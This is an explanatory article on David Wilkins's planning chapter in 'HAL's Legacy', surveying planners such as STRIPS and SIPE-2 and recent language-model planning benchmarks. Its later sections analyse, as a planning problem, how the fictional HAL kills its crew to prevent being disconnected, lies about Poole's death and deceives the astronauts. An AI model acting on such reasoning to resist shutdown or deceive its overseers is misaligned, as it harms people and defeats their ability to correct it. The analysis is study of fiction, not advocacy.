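# David E. Wilkins on AI planning and HAL's plot in "HAL's Legacy"

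## The chapter, its author and its argument

"HAL and Planning" is chapter 14 of *HAL's Legacy: 2001's Computer as Dream and Reality*, a 1997 collection of essays about HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Its author, David E. Wilkins, was a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, and had been writing programs that make plans since the late 1970s. In artificial intelligence (AI), planning means working out in advance a set of actions that will achieve a goal from a given situation. HAL does a fair amount of planning in the film, most memorably when it plots to kill the crew.

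MIT Press timed the book to a fictional birthday. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001*, HAL becomes operational on January 12, 1997 (the film gives 1992). The book's editor, David G. Stork, chief scientist at a Ricoh research centre in California, asked researchers to hold HAL's various abilities up against the state of their own fields. Copies were out early: Stork (1997), in the abstract of *HAL's Legacy*, a talk he gave at Stanford that January, dates the release to October 1996. The chapters run from supercomputer design to the question of blame, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett took on in an essay that MIT Press later reprinted as *Did HAL Commit Murder?*

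The book was intended for non-specialists. Publishers Weekly's *Dave, My Mind is Going* (1996) calls the anthology nontechnical and mentions a web edition in which MIT Press alternated full chapters with abstracts. Hubbard's *Review of HAL's Legacy* (1997) also describes the language as mostly non-specialist. Pham was less impressed, writing in the newspaper review *Dave, Stop, I'm Afraid* (February 1997) that a good part of the book read like a first-year computing textbook. Neither Hubbard nor Pham discusses Wilkins.

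In the contents list of a later printing (1998) of Stork's *HAL's Legacy*, Wilkins's chapter starts on page 305 and the next one on page 333, so it runs to 28 pages at most. Its full title, "'That's something I could not allow to happen': HAL and Planning", slightly alters HAL's line in the film. *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (Dr. Dobb's, 2001) transcribes the line with "cannot" instead of "could not". The line suits a chapter on planning especially well because HAL is talking about the astronauts' plan to disconnect it and explaining why it acted to stop them.

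In the film, the spaceship Discovery is on its way to Jupiter with five astronauts, three of them in hibernation, and HAL runs the ship. Simson Garfinkel, writing in *Wired* for HAL's 1997 birthday, listed HAL's duties as protecting the passengers and completing a secret mission, and noted that HAL could finish the mission alone if something happened to the crew. HAL reports that the AE-35 unit, a part of the ship's antenna, is about to fail. Dave Bowman brings the unit in and finds nothing wrong with it. He and Frank Poole shut themselves in a pod, where HAL cannot hear them, and discuss disconnecting HAL, but HAL reads their lips. LIMSWiki's *HAL (robot)* recounts that HAL then uses a pod to kill Poole, locks Bowman out when he goes out after Poole, and cuts off the life support of the three sleepers. Bowman gets back in through an emergency airlock, without a helmet, and disconnects HAL.

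### Wilkins's programs

Wilkins came to planning through chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he took his doctorate at Stanford in 1979 under John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and then joined SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center. His thesis program was PARADISE (from "pattern recognition applied to directing search"). Most strong chess programs search enormous numbers of positions. PARADISE used a large store of chess knowledge, written as rules, to find plans in a position, and then checked those plans by searching only tens of positions. Wilkins (1979) reported in *Using Plans in Chess* that it had found combinations as deep as 19 ply, a ply being one move by one side. It could look that far ahead because it followed so few lines. However, it handled only tactically sharp middlegame positions, and brute-force programs became the champions.

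Murray Campbell, one of the builders of IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, concluded in the book's chapter on chess that HAL plays in the human style, reasoning explicitly about its moves. Unlike Deep Blue, PARADISE was an attempt at that style.

By 1991 Wilkins thought chess was becoming less useful to AI. In his part of a conference panel, *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), he said chess was good for research because it posed a complex reasoning problem in a simple domain, with its own measure of success and a hostile opponent. But he thought faster hardware was making it less interesting, and he preferred Go. Most of what HAL plans in the film lacks the simple domain and the built-in measure of success.

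At SRI he turned to planners for other kinds of problem. Wilkins and Robinson wrote in *An Interactive Planning System* (1981) that a principal goal was a computer system that interacts with a person. Wilkins developed SIPE, the System for Interactive Planning and Execution Monitoring, at SRI and described it at length in his book *Practical Planning* (1988). Its successor, SIPE-2, is a hierarchical planner, which starts with abstract steps and expands them into detailed ones. People used it to plan the construction of a three-storey office building and to run process lines in a factory. *Applying an AI Planner to Military Operations Planning* (Wilkins and Desimone, 1993) describes a prototype that used SIPE-2 to develop joint military courses of action quickly.

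Wilkins (1990) wrote in *Can AI Planners Solve Practical Problems?* that he knew of no earlier planning system with a significant impact on a problem of practical importance, and that nearly all the field's results were theoretical. He had given the original SIPE several problems, including travel planning and moving aircraft around a carrier deck, but he thought only one, planning for a mobile robot, was reasonably complex and realistic.

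### What a planning problem is

Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990), in a survey of the field, say a planner's job is to find a set of actions that can be expected to bring a system to a desired goal. Wilkins's definition in his 1990 paper adds that the domain must be complex enough that whether an action is appropriate, and what it does, depends on the state of the world at the time. The program therefore has to keep track of what state the world will be in at each point in the plan.

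The parts of a planning problem can be illustrated with someone at home who wants to post a parcel. In the initial state, the parcel is open on the kitchen table, the tape is in a locked shed, and the key to the shed is in the person's pocket. The goal has two conditions, that the parcel is sealed and that it is at the post office. The program also needs operators, which describe the kinds of action available. Each operator lists preconditions (what must be true before the action) and effects (what the action makes true or false).

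| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlock the shed | person at home; key in pocket | shed unlocked |
| Fetch the tape | person at home; shed unlocked | tape in hand |
| Seal the parcel | person and parcel at home; tape in hand | parcel sealed |
| Take the parcel to the post office | person and parcel at home | person and parcel at the post office, no longer at home |

A planner can work backwards from the goal. Sealing the parcel requires having the tape in hand, so "tape in hand" becomes a subgoal, a condition to bring about on the way to the main goal. Getting the tape requires unlocking the shed, which is another subgoal, and the person already has the key. The other half of the goal, getting the parcel to the post office, looks easier because the person and the parcel are both at home and the trip is possible right away. But a program that plans the trip first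 ends up with an open parcel at the counter, because the parcel can only be sealed at home. It then has to go back to the point where it chose the trip and try something else.

In the 1990 paper, Wilkins distinguishes planning from scheduling. In scheduling the set of actions is known, while in planning the program has to come up with it from the current situation and goals. If someone had supplied the four actions and asked only for a timetable, this would be scheduling. He is rather dismissive of the commercial "planning" software of the time, which often did little more than keep track of a plan that people had made.

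### Why Wilkins thought planning was hard

Stork summarises the chapter in his introduction to the book, *The Best-Informed Dream* (1997). He counts four plans that HAL makes in the film: to check the suspect AE-35 unit, to navigate, to find extraterrestrial life once the ship reaches Jupiter, and to kill the crew. According to Stork, Wilkins argues that such planning requires identifying subgoals, anticipating obstacles and retracing steps, among other things. Wilkins then reviews what programs could do and shows how much trouble they have with apparently simple problems in the blocks world, a standard test in which a program restacks blocks on a table, one at a time. Stork concludes that planning is hard, and that neither HAL nor the computer systems of the 1990s were particularly good at it.

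Stacking blocks is difficult for a program partly because the number of possible orders grows so quickly with the number of actions. The four actions in the errand above can go in 24 different orders. In the 1990 paper, Wilkins points out that 52 actions have as many possible orders as a deck of cards, which is about 8 followed by 67 zeros. The program also has to choose which actions to include.

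The same paper gives an example with three blocks. C sits on top of A, B stands alone, and the program has to get A onto B and B onto C. A person sees that C must come off first. The original SIPE, an established planner, was given the goals "A on B" and "B on C". It moved B onto C immediately, which buried A deeper, and then had to put B back on the table. The resulting plan worked but wasted moves. SIPE did find the best plan if somebody added a third goal, that C should be on the table, which was in effect a hint. SIPE-2 produced the best plan for every three-block problem, but Wilkins had to redesign nearly every important algorithm in the system to achieve this, a change made for the sake of building sites as well as blocks.

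Kirkus Reviews (1996) gave Wilkins one sentence, about a different part of the argument. The reviewer wrote that a computer cannot be programmed for every eventuality and that no plan is ever sufficient. This problem is separate from the arithmetic. In the errand, the table of operators does not allow for an empty roll of tape or a post office that has closed early. A planner with unlimited time to search would still produce a plan that fails on such a day, because its description of the world leaves out these possibilities.

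Wilkins had been making this point for years. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins 1984) starts from the observation that things do not always proceed as planned in real-world domains, and in 1990 he called unexpected occurrences the norm in most real situations. He concluded that a program should compare events with the plan and repair the plan when the two differ. The phrase "no plan is ever sufficient" probably needs some qualification, because it is not true of the blocks world, where nothing happens unless the program does it and a correct plan works. As a claim about the real world, it is an argument for monitoring and revising plans rather than against making them.

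### Stork's other verdict

Later in the same introduction, Stork appears to contradict his claim that nobody was any good at planning. He writes that computers had by then met and surpassed the vision of HAL in speech, hardware, planning and chess.

Stork lists areas that can be "narrowly defined and easily specified", and he contrasts them with language understanding and common sense, which have no such limits. Since he gives this reason, he probably did not mean that a program from the 1990s could match HAL only because HAL planned badly, though that explanation is also consistent.

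Read that way, the claim has decent support. Wilkins reported that SIPE-2 took 3 seconds to plan the building of a deck, with its footings, columns and beams, and less than 23 seconds for a structure with four such decks. The plan for the office building was among the most complex construction plans that any program had generated up to 1990, although it left out resources and time. In each case, people had first written down the relevant kinds of action and their effects. Narrowing the domain deals with the difficulty that Kirkus Reviews picked out, because the description of the world can be close to complete, so fewer unexpected events disrupt the plan. The search is still hard, as the three blocks show, and programmers still need shortcuts to manage it.

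HAL's four plans fit this to different degrees. Navigation is close to the ideal case, with known physics and a clear test of success, and testing the AE-35 unit is nearly as close. The search for extraterrestrial life has no agreed list of actions and no obvious way to tell when it is finished. The goal of killing the crew is clear enough, but the crew can make plans too, and they can take actions that HAL has not listed. HAL also handles all four plans with a single system, which no planner of the 1990s came close to doing. Stork's remark therefore holds for planning in a domain that people have already described for the machine, but not for what HAL does in the film.

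Stork himself seems to have moved towards this view. In January 2001, Dr. Dobb's still grouped planning with chess among the narrowly defined areas, much as he had. But *The HAL 9000 Computer and the Vision of 2001* (Stork, 2001), the abstract of a keynote address, lists only chess, hardware and graphics as areas where reality had passed the film, and puts planning among those where it had "fallen far short". Planning programs had not got worse in four years, so he had most likely changed what he was comparing them with.

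## How planning programs of the 1990s built a plan

In the blocks world, a program can move a block only if nothing is on top of it. A block can hold only one other block directly, but the table has room for all of them. The original SIPE wasted moves on a three-block problem called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman of MIT. In this problem, C starts on top of A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

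The shortest solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first and third moves are for getting A onto B, and the second is for getting B onto C. A program that uses the obvious method, achieving one half of the goal and then the other, will never produce this sequence. If it first gets A onto B, by moving C to the table and then A onto B, it has to take A off again to move B onto C, which undoes the first half of the goal. If it first puts B on C, as SIPE did, it has to take B off again before it can move A.

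A planning program could find the steps of a plan by trying everything. Three blocks on a table have 13 possible arrangements: six with all the blocks in one tower, six with a tower of two and a block by itself, and one with every block on the table. Five blocks have 501 arrangements and ten have 58,941,091, about 118,000 times as many. The number of ways to arrange n blocks in k towers is (n!/k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1). The blocks can be lined up in n! orders, and C(n − 1, k − 1) counts the ways to cut the line into k towers at k − 1 of its n − 1 gaps. Dividing by k! is necessary because the towers' positions on the table don't matter. Adding the results for every k from 1 to n gives the total.

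A person can get around all this by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This trick always works and never takes more than two moves per block, although the plan is often longer than necessary. A general planning program does not have the trick unless somebody supplies it. Much of the later disagreement about method was over how much knowledge of this sort people should supply.

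### STRIPS, unordered steps and hierarchies

STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published at SRI in 1971, gave the field its standard way of describing actions. For example, the operator for moving block x from block y to block z has the preconditions that x is on y and that nothing is on x or z. Its effects are that x is on z instead of y, y is clear, and z is no longer clear. STRIPS treats everything else as unchanged. This saves a great deal of work, because a purely logical description has to state that moving x leaves every other block in place. Wilkins knew of an unpublished, purely logical planner that took hours to solve simple blocks-world problems, while SIPE-2 needed about a second.

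STRIPS operators describe moves but not their order, and STRIPS worked on one goal at a time, so it still ran into the Sussman anomaly. The next remedy was to leave steps unordered until something forces an order. For the three blocks, the planner can begin with "A onto B" and "B onto C", unordered. A must be clear before it can move, so the planner adds "C to the table". It then looks for threats, which are actions that would undo a condition the plan still depends on. Moving A onto B would cover B, which must be clear for its own move, so "B onto C" has to come before "A onto B". Moving B onto C would cover C, which must also be clear for its own move, so "C to the table" has to come first. That leaves only the three-move solution, and the planner has not had to try the other five orders.

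Leaving steps unordered makes it hard to tell whether a condition holds at a given point in the plan. David Chapman proved in 1987 that answering this question exactly is NP-complete for a reasonably expressive planner, so all known exact methods can take exponentially long in bad cases. The original SIPE avoided some of this work because it could only put one whole subplan before or after another and could not mix their steps. It therefore did badly on the three blocks, whose solution mixes the steps of two subplans. On the deck from Wilkins's 1990 paper, this restriction would also have made the crew pour two footings, then wait while carpenters put up two columns and a beam before pouring the third. SIPE-2 dropped the restriction and could schedule all the footings together.

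Ordering the steps is only part of the difficulty when a plan has hundreds of them, and hierarchical planning reduces the rest by starting from a few abstract tasks. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, describe the usual modern form. The planner has a library of methods, each of which breaks a task into subtasks and has preconditions for when it applies. The planner keeps replacing tasks with subtasks until only executable actions remain. For example, "Build the deck" is broken into placing four beams and laying a surface on them, each beam needs two columns, and each column needs a footing. The planner searches only the action sequences that its methods can produce. This removes most of the search, but the planner will miss a good plan if nobody wrote a method that leads to it.

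### SIPE-2 at work

SIPE-2 used all of these ideas. Its best-documented application was at one of the world's largest breweries, where Wilkins applied it to the daily scheduling of six packaging lines. Pipes connected the lines to beer tanks in different cellars, and the brewery had over 300 products, many of them the same beer with a different label.

One of the brewery operators connects a tank to a packaging line without flushing the pipe. Its preconditions are that the pipe runs to the right cellar, is not already connected to this tank, and is either clean or full of the same beer. The operator contains a small plan rather than a single action: connect both ends of the pipe, in either order, and then check the connection. Wilkins put this operator ahead of the one that flushes the pipe, so SIPE-2 tried it first and wasted less beer. As with the table trick, a person had worked this out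 in advance.

The operator uses a variable for the pipe, and each precondition adds a constraint on what the variable can stand for. SIPE-2 can choose a specific pipe later, when other decisions have narrowed the options. A planner that chooses early is more likely to choose wrongly and have to backtrack. Wilkins could also declare the pipe a resource, and SIPE-2 would then automatically avoid conflicts over its use.

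SIPE-2 could also deduce some effects from general rules, so an operator did not have to list them all. The effects of a robot's movement depend on where it is and what it is holding, and writing a separate operator for every combination would soon become impractical. Such deductions took up around 70% of SIPE-2's effort in a mobile robot problem, but none in construction, because pouring concrete has the same effects every time.

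To keep planning fast, Wilkins gave up the guarantee that the plan was valid at every stage. When SIPE-2 checked whether a condition held, it only established that some ordering of the steps would make it hold, and it did not enforce that ordering. Two checks could therefore rely on contradictory orderings. After each level of expansion, separate routines called plan critics looked for the resulting conflicts and fixed them. The program also stopped at the first valid plan it found, which was not guaranteed to be the best. Its language gave every action a definite outcome, so a user could not specify that a valve sticks one time in ten, and in its model, only the agents it controlled could change the world.

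Wilkins complained that planning researchers seldom published run times, and he published his own, from a Symbolics workstation of the period:

| Problem | Goals and actions generated | Facts describing the start | Operators | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks world | 20 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four discs | 800 | 35 | 14 | 80 |
| Mobile robot | 175 | 250 | 50 | 20 |
| Three-storey office building | 1,450 | 112 | 10 | 370 |
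| Brewery | 1,100 | 2,000 | 40 | 210 |

Problems with longer descriptions did not always take longer to solve. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with a 15-move solution, took four times as long as the robot problem. The office building needed only 10 operators but took the longest, because it had more than 100 tasks that began mostly unordered. The brewery plan covered about 20 production runs. Writing down and debugging the brewery's knowledge took three months of work, and extending SIPE-2 took three more. The brewery did not use the resulting prototype, though the company was paying for further development.

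SOCAP, the military planner built on SIPE-2, was also a prototype. In *SOCAP*, Desimone reports demonstrations at US Central Command and the Pentagon in early 1992. The system's plans had roughly 100 to 200 actions at the most detailed level, and it used 50 to 100 operators and around 1,200 predicates, or statements about the situation.

SRI then adapted the military system for the US Coast Guard, which wanted to know where to keep its equipment for cleaning up oil spills. Desimone and Agosta (1996) describe this prototype in *Spill Response System Configuration Study*. They tried it on two major spills in San Francisco Bay. SIPE-2 took a forecast of where the oil would drift and expanded objectives, such as protecting a stretch of shore, into the delivery and use of particular equipment. After each level, it checked for conflicts. For example, a boom (a floating barrier) across a harbour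 can block the boats that need to unload skimmed oil there, much like putting B onto C too early. The user made the final choice of equipment.

### How much knowledge to build in

Wilkins and Marie desJardins argued in 2001 that the field needed more planners of this kind, with large amounts of knowledge about their domains. They worried about the popularity of planners such as Graphplan (Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst, 1995) and SATPLAN (Henry Kautz and Bart Selman, 1996), which needed only STRIPS-style descriptions of the actions. These programs turned the whole problem into a graph or a large logical formula and solved it with fast general-purpose search.

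The best argument for using knowledge was that STRIPS descriptions handle many features of real problems badly, such as deadlines, quantities and overlapping actions. Methods can break a military goal such as air superiority into smaller goals, but a planner limited to basic actions would need a list of thousands or millions of acceptable final states. People can also follow a hierarchical plan more easily, because it uses their own concepts. Wilkins and desJardins pointed to hierarchical planners that had handled thousands of objects and produced plans with hundreds or thousands of actions. One of the large problems that the general planners had solved involved 9 packages, 5 trucks, 2 aeroplanes and 15 locations.

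Writing down all this knowledge takes a lot of work, however, and much of that work has to be repeated for each new domain. Wilkins and desJardins accepted this criticism, although they doubted that a good encoding for a general planner took any less effort. General planners are also easier to compare, since they can all run on the same test problems without hand-written advice. And the delivery problem is harder than it looks, because problems of that size have between 10^16 and 10^19 configurations.

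The numbers for the hierarchical planners come from domains where experts had already removed most of the choices, and the brewery planner often found a schedule without backtracking. The general planners had to deal with the configurations themselves, so the two sets of numbers do not measure the same thing. The evidence supports Wilkins on what was useful in the 1990s, but it shows little about which programs were better at searching.

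Later competitions suggest that the two approaches work best together, as Wilkins and desJardins had thought likely. Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues note in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) that the winner of the first international contest for hierarchical planners, in 2020, had no explicit search guidance beyond the hierarchy itself, but few planners with such guidance had entered. In 2023, planners built on PANDA, which adds general-purpose guidance to a hierarchy, won every track for tasks in a fixed order.

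### Is planning still hard?

Language models were at first much worse at this than any of the programs above. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested them on 360 new problems from eight domains and checked every plan with a separate program. The 45 blocks-world problems had up to 477 blocks. They compared the models with LAMA and Scorpion Maidu, two modern general planners that use little domain knowledge. They also repeated every problem with its names replaced by random strings. This doesn't affect a general planner, but it removes familiar words that a language model might rely on.

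| System | All problems (360) | Blocks world (45) | All problems, names replaced (360) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 34 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 29 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 35 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 21 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 28 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 19 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the blocks world even without the names, so training on similar problems may account for part of its score, but probably not most of it. In the four domains that the model never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems in total after the names were replaced. The models are still uneven. On problems about planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 and LAMA solved 34. The models also need far more computing power than the general planners, which used a single processor core and often finished in seconds.

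These tests accept any plan that works. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether the plans are also as short as possible. Their abstract describes Gemini 3 Pro as tracking the optimum with near-perfect precision, but the detailed results are more mixed. In one series, where the number of blocks to collect rose to 220, the model solved about 58% of the problems and found a shortest plan for only 21%. It did find shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 such blocks, while LAMA had difficulty from about 25. But each of these blocks started in a different tower, so the model could dig them out one by one. When the researchers put two of them in each tower, just as A and C share a tower in the Sussman anomaly, the success rate stayed the same but the share of shortest plans fell to 10%.

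Models have nearly solved smaller tests. The blocks-world problems in PlanBench, an older benchmark, have at most five blocks. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench tasks without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but it reached 100% on three of the four with a system that used a formal planning language. OpenAI's older o3 model had more trouble carrying out a plan step by step. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent built on o3 completed 60% to 80% of the solvable blocks-world scenarios, though it correctly identified all the impossible ones.

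So the blocks world no longer supports the verdict that planning is hard for computers, at least when any working plan will do. The verdict holds up better on long tasks where the model must discover which actions are available or track their effects itself. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests planning with very large collections of software tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77% of the tasks right, and most other models got less than 60%. On the long tasks in *GAVEL* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 24.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 38.6%. Both came close to 100% when a separate program checked and repaired their plans using an explicit model of the world. Many of the errors this removed were actions that were impossible at that point in the plan, which the preconditions in a STRIPS operator are meant to prevent.

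Other researchers are combining language models with hierarchical planners. Meneguzzi and colleagues had models write Python code to guide the search, while a conventional program did the planning, so bad guidance could slow the search but not produce an invalid plan. With the model and search method for each domain fixed in advance, this solved 143 of 180 problems, compared with 132 and 130 for two standard kinds of guidance in the same planner. Choosing the best model after seeing the results raised the total to 155. The best version of PANDA solved 153.

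People had still written the methods for all of those domains, work that critics of Wilkins's approach had complained about. Rizzo and colleagues describe ChatHTN, which queries ChatGPT for a way to break down a task when the planner has no suitable method. A later version, described in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025), turns ChatGPT's answers into methods the planner can reuse.

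## HAL's killings written as a planning problem

HAL's goal in *2001* is to complete the mission, and nobody gives it the goal of killing anyone. The killings follow because completing the mission seems to require that HAL keep working. The planning terms used for the parcel and the blocks are enough to show how this happens. The operators below are illustrations drawn from the film, not Wilkins's own.

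Some conditions in a plan have to stay true for a long time. Wilkins (1985), in *Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE*, describes how his program kept track of them. SIPE linked each goal in a plan to the later step that needed it, and the goal had to stay true until that step. If a goal was already true when the program came to it, SIPE marked it as a "phantom", which it didn't have to achieve but still had to monitor. "HAL is working" would be a phantom in the plan for the Jupiter mission, because it is true at launch and everything HAL does afterwards depends on it.

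Disconnecting HAL would make the condition false, so it is a threat to the plan, much as moving A onto B too early was. With the blocks, the planner could remove the threat by reordering its own steps. HAL cannot reorder the crew's steps, but it can make one of the preconditions for disconnection false, and doing so becomes a subgoal.

| Operator | Who can do it | Preconditions | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
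| Disconnect HAL | crew | someone alive, awake and aboard; a way into HAL's memory room | HAL not working |
| Kill Poole | HAL | Poole outside the ship; an empty pod under HAL's control | Poole dead |
| Lock Bowman out | HAL | Bowman outside the ship; pod bay doors under HAL's control | Bowman unable to use the pod bay |
| Cut off life support | HAL | sleepers in hibernation; their life support under HAL's control | sleepers dead |
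| Use the emergency airlock | crew | someone in a pod beside the airlock; helmet on | that person aboard |

HAL could also protect itself by locking the memory room or by talking the crew out of disconnecting it. Nothing in the table makes killing worse than locking a door. A planner that stops at the first valid plan, as SIPE-2 did, would use whichever method it tried first. To rule out killing, a programmer would have to add the crew's survival to the goals.

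HAL apparently already has the goal of protecting the passengers, since Garfinkel (1997), in *Happy Birthday, HAL*, lists this among its duties. If that goal were as firm as the mission, the killings would be threats to the plan, and a planner would have to find another way or report that there was none. HAL must therefore rank the crew's safety below the mission or have dropped it from its goals.

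The mission also depends on HAL less than HAL seems to think. Bowman and Poole plan to disconnect only its higher functions and leave the automatic systems running. The humorous article *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007) raises the question of why the designers included the higher functions if the ship can finish the mission without them. Bowman reaches Jupiter after disconnecting HAL, so "HAL is working" was probably not a necessary condition for getting there. Garfinkel still counts the mission as a failure because Discovery never comes home.

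### The plot in order

HAL predicts that the AE-35 unit will fail completely within 72 hours. When Bowman brings the unit in and tests show nothing wrong, HAL recommends putting it back and letting it fail, so that the cause will be easier to trace. Mission Control then reports that its own computer indicates HAL is mistaken. HAL blames human error, according to the Humanities Institute's summary of the film.

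Bowman and Poole go into the pod to talk. Before they say anything important, they switch off the communications and order HAL to rotate the pod, but nothing happens. According to *Evil AI @ The Movies*, HAL has read the order on Bowman's lips and ignores it to make the two men think they are alone. This is plausible, but the film doesn't show HAL reading their lips until later in the conversation.

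Bowman and Poole agree to put the unit back and to disconnect HAL if the unit doesn't fail. If HAL still believes its prediction that the unit will fail, it doesn't need to do anything, because the failure will prove HAL right. Instead, HAL kills Poole before he can reinstall the unit. Either HAL no longer trusts the prediction or it isn't willing to rely on it.

After Poole leaves his pod to work on the antenna, HAL attacks him with the pod and cuts off his air. When Bowman asks what happened, HAL lies that it doesn't have enough information. Bowman goes after Poole in another pod, leaving his helmet behind. While he is away, HAL switches off the life support of the three hibernating crew members.

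Garfinkel calls these three deaths a precaution. Sleeping people cannot disconnect anything, so they are a danger to HAL only if somebody wakes them. In Clarke's novel, Bowman decides to wake them. He asks for manual control of the hibernation system, and HAL resists, according to LitCharts' summary. Nobody in the film mentions waking the sleepers, so HAL would have to be thinking further ahead than the conversation it watched.

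Bowman comes back with Poole's body in the pod's arms, and HAL refuses to open the doors. Bowman says he will go in through the emergency airlock. HAL answers that he will find this "rather difficult" without his helmet and ends the conversation. Bowman lets go of the body, opens the airlock with the pod's arms, and fires the explosive bolts on the pod's door. This throws him into the airlock, where he closes the hatch and lets the air in. He puts on a helmet before he goes to disconnect HAL.

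### Where HAL adapts and where the plan breaks

Wilkins's 1985 paper divides recovery from a surprise into four stages. The program records what has changed, finds the parts of the plan this disrupts, changes the plan, and checks that the changes don't conflict with the remaining steps. SIPE recorded a surprise by adding an imaginary action called "Mother Nature" to the plan, straight after the action in progress. The surprise was the effect of this action, so SIPE could reason about it like any other effect. The program then looked for later steps that relied on something no longer true. To repair the plan, it could insert new goals and call the ordinary planner to achieve them, keeping as much of the old plan as possible.

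Surprises could also be helpful, in which case SIPE looked for steps it could skip. Bowman's trip after Poole would be one such surprise. While Bowman is aboard, HAL has to find a way to deal with him, but once he leaves, HAL only has to keep the doors shut. Bowman also forgets his helmet, which helps HAL further.

*Evil AI @ The Movies* gives HAL more credit, arguing that it correctly anticipates that Bowman will rush out to retrieve the body in a state where he is likely to make mistakes. That would be impressive planning, but a program that only reacted to good luck would behave the same way in the film.

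SIPE would have had trouble with HAL's lip-reading. It had no cameras, and Wilkins assumed that a person or another program would supply new facts in a form the planner could use. He called the step from camera images to such facts crucial for a robot but left it for later. HAL gets from the image of a moving mouth to "they are planning to disconnect me" without help. According to *HAL Origins*, Clarke thought the lip-reading scene was the only one in the film that was technologically implausible for 2001.

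The other difficulty is that nothing in HAL's plan has gone wrong yet when it reads the men's lips. SIPE looked for problems caused by events that had already happened. It had no built-in way to represent someone else's plan, so unless a programmer had written a special rule, it would not have detected the threat of disconnection before it was shut down.

HAL's plan fails at the airlock. If HAL describes the airlock as the table does, with a helmet as a precondition, the operator doesn't apply to Bowman, who has no helmet, and the plan to lock him out looks complete. But that description is wrong, because a fit person can survive a few seconds in a vacuum. HAL's reply suggests that it knows this, since "rather difficult" does not mean impossible. SIPE-2 could not have represented an action as difficult but possible, because its preconditions were either true or false and its actions had definite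 outcomes. HAL apparently can, yet it does nothing more to stop Bowman, perhaps because it has no action that would block a hatch he can open from outside.

Once Bowman is inside, HAL can only try to persuade him. It admits to some very poor decisions, promises that its work will return to normal, and says that it wants to help. This is still a kind of replanning, aimed at a precondition missing from the table, that Bowman must be willing to disconnect HAL. Dennett places HAL's stated enthusiasm for the mission somewhere between sincerity and a desperate ploy.

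HAL's plan in the novel is stronger because one action, letting the air out of the ship, can kill Bowman and the sleepers together. According to the LitCharts summary, Bowman survives by reaching an emergency shelter with its own oxygen. Letting the air out would no longer work by the end of the film, because Bowman is wearing his helmet.

Wilkins and his colleagues were also working on HAL's ability to respond quickly without giving up on long plans. A planner that needs 210 seconds, as SIPE-2 did for the brewery, is too slow to respond while someone is steering a pod towards a hatch. Their system, Cypress, combined SIPE-2 with a program that reacted to events by running ready-made procedures. In *Planning and Reacting in Uncertain and Dynamic Environments*, Wilkins, Myers and colleagues (1995) wanted agents that could change their plans in response to events while carrying on with their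 other activities. The planner and the reactive program also needed a common way to exchange instructions, so *A Common Knowledge Representation for Plan Generation and Reactive Execution* (Wilkins and Myers, 1995) describes ACT, a language for both.

Cypress had already been used for fault diagnosis on the Space Shuttle and for military operations, according to Wilkins and Myers (1994) in *Integrating Planning and Reactive Control*. HAL does something close to this fault diagnosis when it reports on the AE-35. It also does what Cypress was built for when it keeps running the ship while changing its plans for the crew, and when it answers Bowman immediately at the doors. Faster reactions would probably not have saved HAL at the airlock, because it had time to discuss the route with Bowman before he used it.

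### Planning against people

Programs of the 1990s were much further from being able to devise the deception in the plot. A programmer can write the trick in the pod as an operator with the precondition "Bowman is testing whether HAL can hear" and the effect "Bowman believes HAL cannot hear". SIPE-2 could have stored this effect like any other fact, but a person would have had to think of the trick first. To invent it, a planner needs general knowledge of how people form beliefs and act on them.

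Garfinkel makes a similar point about the plot as a whole. He doubts that anyone programmed HAL with a recipe for eliminating the crew, so he reasons that it must have made its own plan, using common sense about people. His examples come from Doug Lenat, who was building a large database of common-sense rules. Two of them are that dead people stay dead and that sleeping people can't act deliberately.

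A STRIPS-style planner has the first rule built in, because it treats every fact as unchanged until an action changes it. From the second rule, HAL could infer that the sleepers are harmless for the moment. But neither rule would help HAL work out what Bowman will conclude when the pod doesn't turn.

Chess programs did plan against an opponent, usually by assuming that the opponent would always find the best move. In his chess chapter, which *HAL Origins* reproduces, Murray Campbell notices that HAL plays differently: early in its game with Poole, it sets a trap with a move that is probably not the best available. The best reply would have given Poole the advantage, but the obvious reply loses. Campbell infers that HAL knows roughly how well Poole plays and is exploiting that knowledge.

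Like HAL's chess move against Poole, locking Bowman out works only if the opponent doesn't make the best reply, which for Bowman is to go through the airlock without a helmet. HAL judged Poole correctly but misjudged whether Bowman would dare to try this.

In chess, both players see the whole board, but Bowman doesn't know what HAL has seen, and HAL can't be sure what Bowman will risk. Bridge is a closer comparison because players hide their cards. The declarer, who plays both their own hand and their partner's, sees 26 of the 52 cards. The other 26 can be divided between the two opponents in 10,400,600 ways, and each division allows an enormous number of sequences of play.

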